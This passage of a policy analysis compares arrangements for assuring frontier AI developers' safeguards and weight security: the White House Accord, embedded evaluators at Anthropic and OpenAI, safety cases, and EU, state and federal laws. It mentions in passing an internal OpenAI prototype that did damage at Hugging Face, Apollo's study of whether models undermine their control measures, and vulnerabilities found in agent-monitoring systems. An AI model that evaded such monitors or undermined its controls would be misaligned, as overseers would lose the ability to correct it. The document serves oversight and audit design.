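The Accord is less useful against the theft of model weights. Its first layer mentions cybersecurity, but as an area in which a model could be dangerous. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints the full phrase as "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". None of the four layers mentions protecting the weights, so an auditor could do everything the Accord requires without learning which employees can copy them.

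Officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards and will aim to have the board committees meet to review compliance. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against, although an accountant would normally want to see the criteria before accepting the work.

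The auditors will report to the board committee, so the arrangement might give the directors real assurance. A hospital would get no assurance from it unless the company published the auditors' conclusion, which the four layers don't require.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding". According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. Breaking a public promise could still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC would presumably look into a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned.

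### Evaluators inside the companies

Seventeen days before the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to his company, with desks, badges and laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

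Anthropic has done more to keep its promise. In October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better than those METR and Redwood had for their review of the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information.

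Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. A customer who hears that Anthropic has "outside evaluators" would need to know which tier they are in.

By early November METR had published reviews of two other parts of that report, on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and on the automation of AI research. Earlier in the year it had also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This work bears on containment and on how models behave, but it provides little evidence about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights.

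Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell, who works for a cybersecurity company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of this size would struggle just to keep up with the documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

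The more of a company's internal records evaluators read, the more likely they are to find serious problems. Suppose ten of the records would each reveal one. Evaluators who read a random 5% of all the records would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and if they read 20%, the chance would be about 89%. These figures apply only if the evaluators choose what to read, because if the company chooses, the chance could be zero in either case.

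OpenAI's arrangements give evaluators less choice. In July and August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its working safeguards. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers were not free to disclose any redactions.

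On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the measures that control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
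- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These projects are useful, but they fall short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably make an employee hesitate to report something awkward.

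OpenAI replies that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it is not what Altman promised.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The same post describes how the publication rules work. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The effect is something like an accountant's qualified opinion, since readers don't learn the fact but do learn that there is a gap.

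Transluce won't be able to tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one of these.

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If OpenAI counts the four assessors as its external auditor, the Accord's third layer would depend on four partial studies, and nobody would have to judge whether the company's controls work as a whole.

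### Graded audits and safety cases

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which auditors would use to report how thorough their work was. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At AAL-4, auditors would check continuously and use methods strong enough to catch a company trying to deceive them.

These levels rate how thorough an audit is. They are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which rate a company's defences. An auditor might conclude from an AAL-1 audit that one developer meets SL4, and from a much deeper audit that another meets only SL2. A cautious customer could reasonably trust the second conclusion more, even though it is less favourable.

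A higher assurance level should mean a higher detection rate, so a clean result should justify more confidence. Nobody has measured the detection rate for any of the four levels, so a label could not be converted into a percentage, but readers could still use it to distinguish a quick look from a long investigation.

Auditors also need something to audit, and a safety case is one way to provide it. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Take the claim that a criminal group can't steal a model's weights. It might depend on five others:

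- Every copy of the weights is on a server the company knows about.
- No one person can export a copy.
- Monitoring would detect a slow leak.
- Staff would act on an alarm quickly.
- No supplier's product offers a way around these protections.

An auditor can then see which claims have weak support. A penetration test might provide evidence for the second claim, but the fourth needs records of how staff have handled real alarms, and OpenAI's records from June would have been evidence against that claim.

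Laying out the argument also shows how quickly doubts add up. If all five claims have to be true, and an auditor treats them as independent and is 95% confident in each, the auditor should be only about 77% confident in the whole argument (0.95⁵). To be 95% confident in the whole, the auditor would need about 99% confidence in each claim.

The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a reviewer who follows their outline may never think of a risk they left out. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports face a version of this problem because METR is mostly responding to the company's own case. A safety case therefore works best when the reviewer can also search the company's records for things the case doesn't mention.

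### Laws that require disclosure or testing

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to secure their models as well as describe their security. The requirement covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

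Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. Those are close to the attackers in RAND's SL3. Signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test it. These requirements fall short of a full audit because no independent party has to publish a conclusion on whether a company has met its security goal.

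The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That month it asked developers about their security practices. A written answer is still the company's own account, but a misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine, so officials have more reason to trust a response to such a request than a voluntary statement. A customer who can't see the response gains little directly.

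California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights, and a report on each new frontier model. The report must state how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require developers to use any. A company may not make materially false statements about how it manages these risks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

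SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A spy who copied the weights might do no such harm for years, so a developer that discovered the theft might have no duty under that provision to report it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach as California's SB 53, relying on published frameworks and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Both laws cover security mainly by making companies describe their practices.

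### Laws on audits and auditors

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits from 2028. How much these audits improve security will depend on whether auditors test the protection of model weights or only confirm that the company has a policy on it.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California had just enacted laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. OpenAI had supported two bills on this subject. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* describes SB 813 as overall infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 as a bill on standards for AI auditors. As described there, neither bill requires developers to make disclosures, run tests or undergo an audit, and neither directly addresses their security. The bills could still matter a good deal, because an audit requirement like the one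 in Illinois needs vetted auditors.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would combine these measures. It would require developers to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risks, security procedures and safeguards. Independent verification organisations would audit the developers, and the Commerce Department would oversee those organisations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would take place twice a year. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* adds that large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government.

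Of the proposals here, this comes closest to requiring assurance about both safeguards and security. But it was only a discussion draft, and it would override state laws on AI models for three years. If Congress passed it in 2027, it might block Illinois's audits before they began. A weaker final version could therefore leave the public with less outside checking than the states had planned.

### Mandatory review before release

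Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations.

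The bill requires disclosure to the government and testing by the government. As MeriTalk describes it, the review covers what a model can do and does not have the NSA inspect the developer's own defences. This omission is strange given the agency's expertise, though officials could presumably raise the subject in their recommendations.

A binding review would let outsiders infer more from a release. Suppose a hospital administrator is 50% confident that a model's safeguards are adequate, the NSA always judges them correctly, and every model with adequate safeguards goes on sale. If the review stopped 95% of models with inadequate safeguards, the model's release would raise the administrator's confidence to about 95%, even if the NSA published nothing. The figure was 67% in the earlier example, where private pressure stopped half of such models.

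However, the bill permits deployment if the government fails to finish the review in time. An understaffed agency might miss many deadlines. If half of the inadequate models went on sale because time ran out, the administrator's confidence would fall back to 67%. The NSA could prevent this confusion by stating publicly, in one line per model, whether it had completed the review.

Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace this kind of review because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. He is largely right about the dangers his bill covers, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

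But the argument doesn't show that government review can replace private audits. An auditor doesn't need a clearance to check whether staff responded to an alarm, whether a dismissed employee still has access, or whether a repaired safeguard works. Government capacity is also limited, as CAISSI has only about 30 people. Private auditors and government reviewers would mostly check different things, and the shortage of people with clearances matters most where a developer claims to be secure against states.

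### Objections to outside auditors

Good experimental evidence supports the long-standing worry that auditors report less truthfully when the companies they audit pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

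AI developers also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR can meet that condition more easily than most because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. But an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs its permission to return, and people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The Gujarat results suggest that a public body should assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund, an arrangement that neither the Accord nor the embedded pilots use.

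Some critics doubt that anyone can audit a frontier developer without agreed criteria. OpenAI says that standards for embedded assessments don't exist yet, and it hopes that its recommendations in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) will inform them. The signatories to the Accord have agreed to meet regularly to write standards, although Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

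Auditors can start without a common standard by checking whether a company does what it has publicly said it does. For example, if a developer promises two-person approval for copying weights, auditors can check whether it has that control in place. However, a company can pass this kind of audit by promising little. Google DeepMind, which in 2025 planned only SL2 for some dangerous models, might do better than a rival that promised more. Common criteria will eventually be necessary, but existing promises are worth checking in the meantime.

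Delay is a more serious objection to review before release than to audits. An auditor can examine a company twice a year without holding up any particular model, but a 60-day review would make a good defensive model reach hospitals and software companies two months later. The delay matters less than it may seem if developers plan for it, because new models could still arrive just as often.

If officials treated a new safeguard as a substantial modification, the developer might have to wait 30 days before fixing a jailbreak that attackers were already using. An exception for urgent fixes, with the NSA checking the change afterwards, would solve most of this problem.

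Finally, outsiders with deep access give attackers another target. METR reports two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its staff.

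Working on the developer's premises removes much of this risk. During the summer test at OpenAI, the reviewers used company devices that never left the building, so a thief who stole METR's laptops would have gotten nothing from that work. Anthropic keeps METR's embedded team separate even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. Companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Some risk remains, because evaluators can remember what they read and a spy could recruit them. But evaluators add only a few people to the employees who already have the same access, and they may well find weaknesses that would have let in far more dangerous people.

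### The alternatives compared

The table applies the four tests of assurance to the main arrangements as they stood in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Does the evidence bear on safeguards and security? | Access | Independence and competence | Conclusion that outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting to CAISSI or UK AISI | Safeguards sometimes, weight security hardly at all | Good for models and filters, at the developer's discretion | No fees from developers, but political pressure and few staff | Rarely |
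| White House Accord | Containment and model behaviour, with no mention of weight theft | For each company and its auditor to agree | The company chooses the auditor | Not required |
| METR at Anthropic | Mostly containment and model behaviour | Close to an employee's, with some exclusions | Strong expertise, small team, chosen by the company | Yes, with redactions METR can dispute |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Alignment, monitoring and related tests | Limited by project and by approved contacts | Strong expertise, chosen by the company | Partly, with limits that differ by assessor |
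| Graded audits (proposed) | Both, if the scope includes them | Deeper at higher levels | Depends on who appoints and pays | Yes, with a stated level of assurance |
| EU AI Act and code | Both | The Commission can demand documents and evaluations | Public regulator, with independent experts if needed | Limited, since most reports go to the regulator |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Both, in the developer's own words | None for an outside checker | No independent check required | Published frameworks, but no independent conclusion |
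| Illinois SB 315 | Safeguards, and security if the scope includes it | Depends on the audit terms | Outside auditors from 2028 | Depends on what the auditors publish |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Both | Depends on the final text | Private auditors under Commerce Department oversight | Depends on what the auditors publish |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Capabilities, and safeguards through recommendations | Mandatory access to models and safety information | Cleared experts, inside an agency with its own cyber mission | Only by inference from a release |
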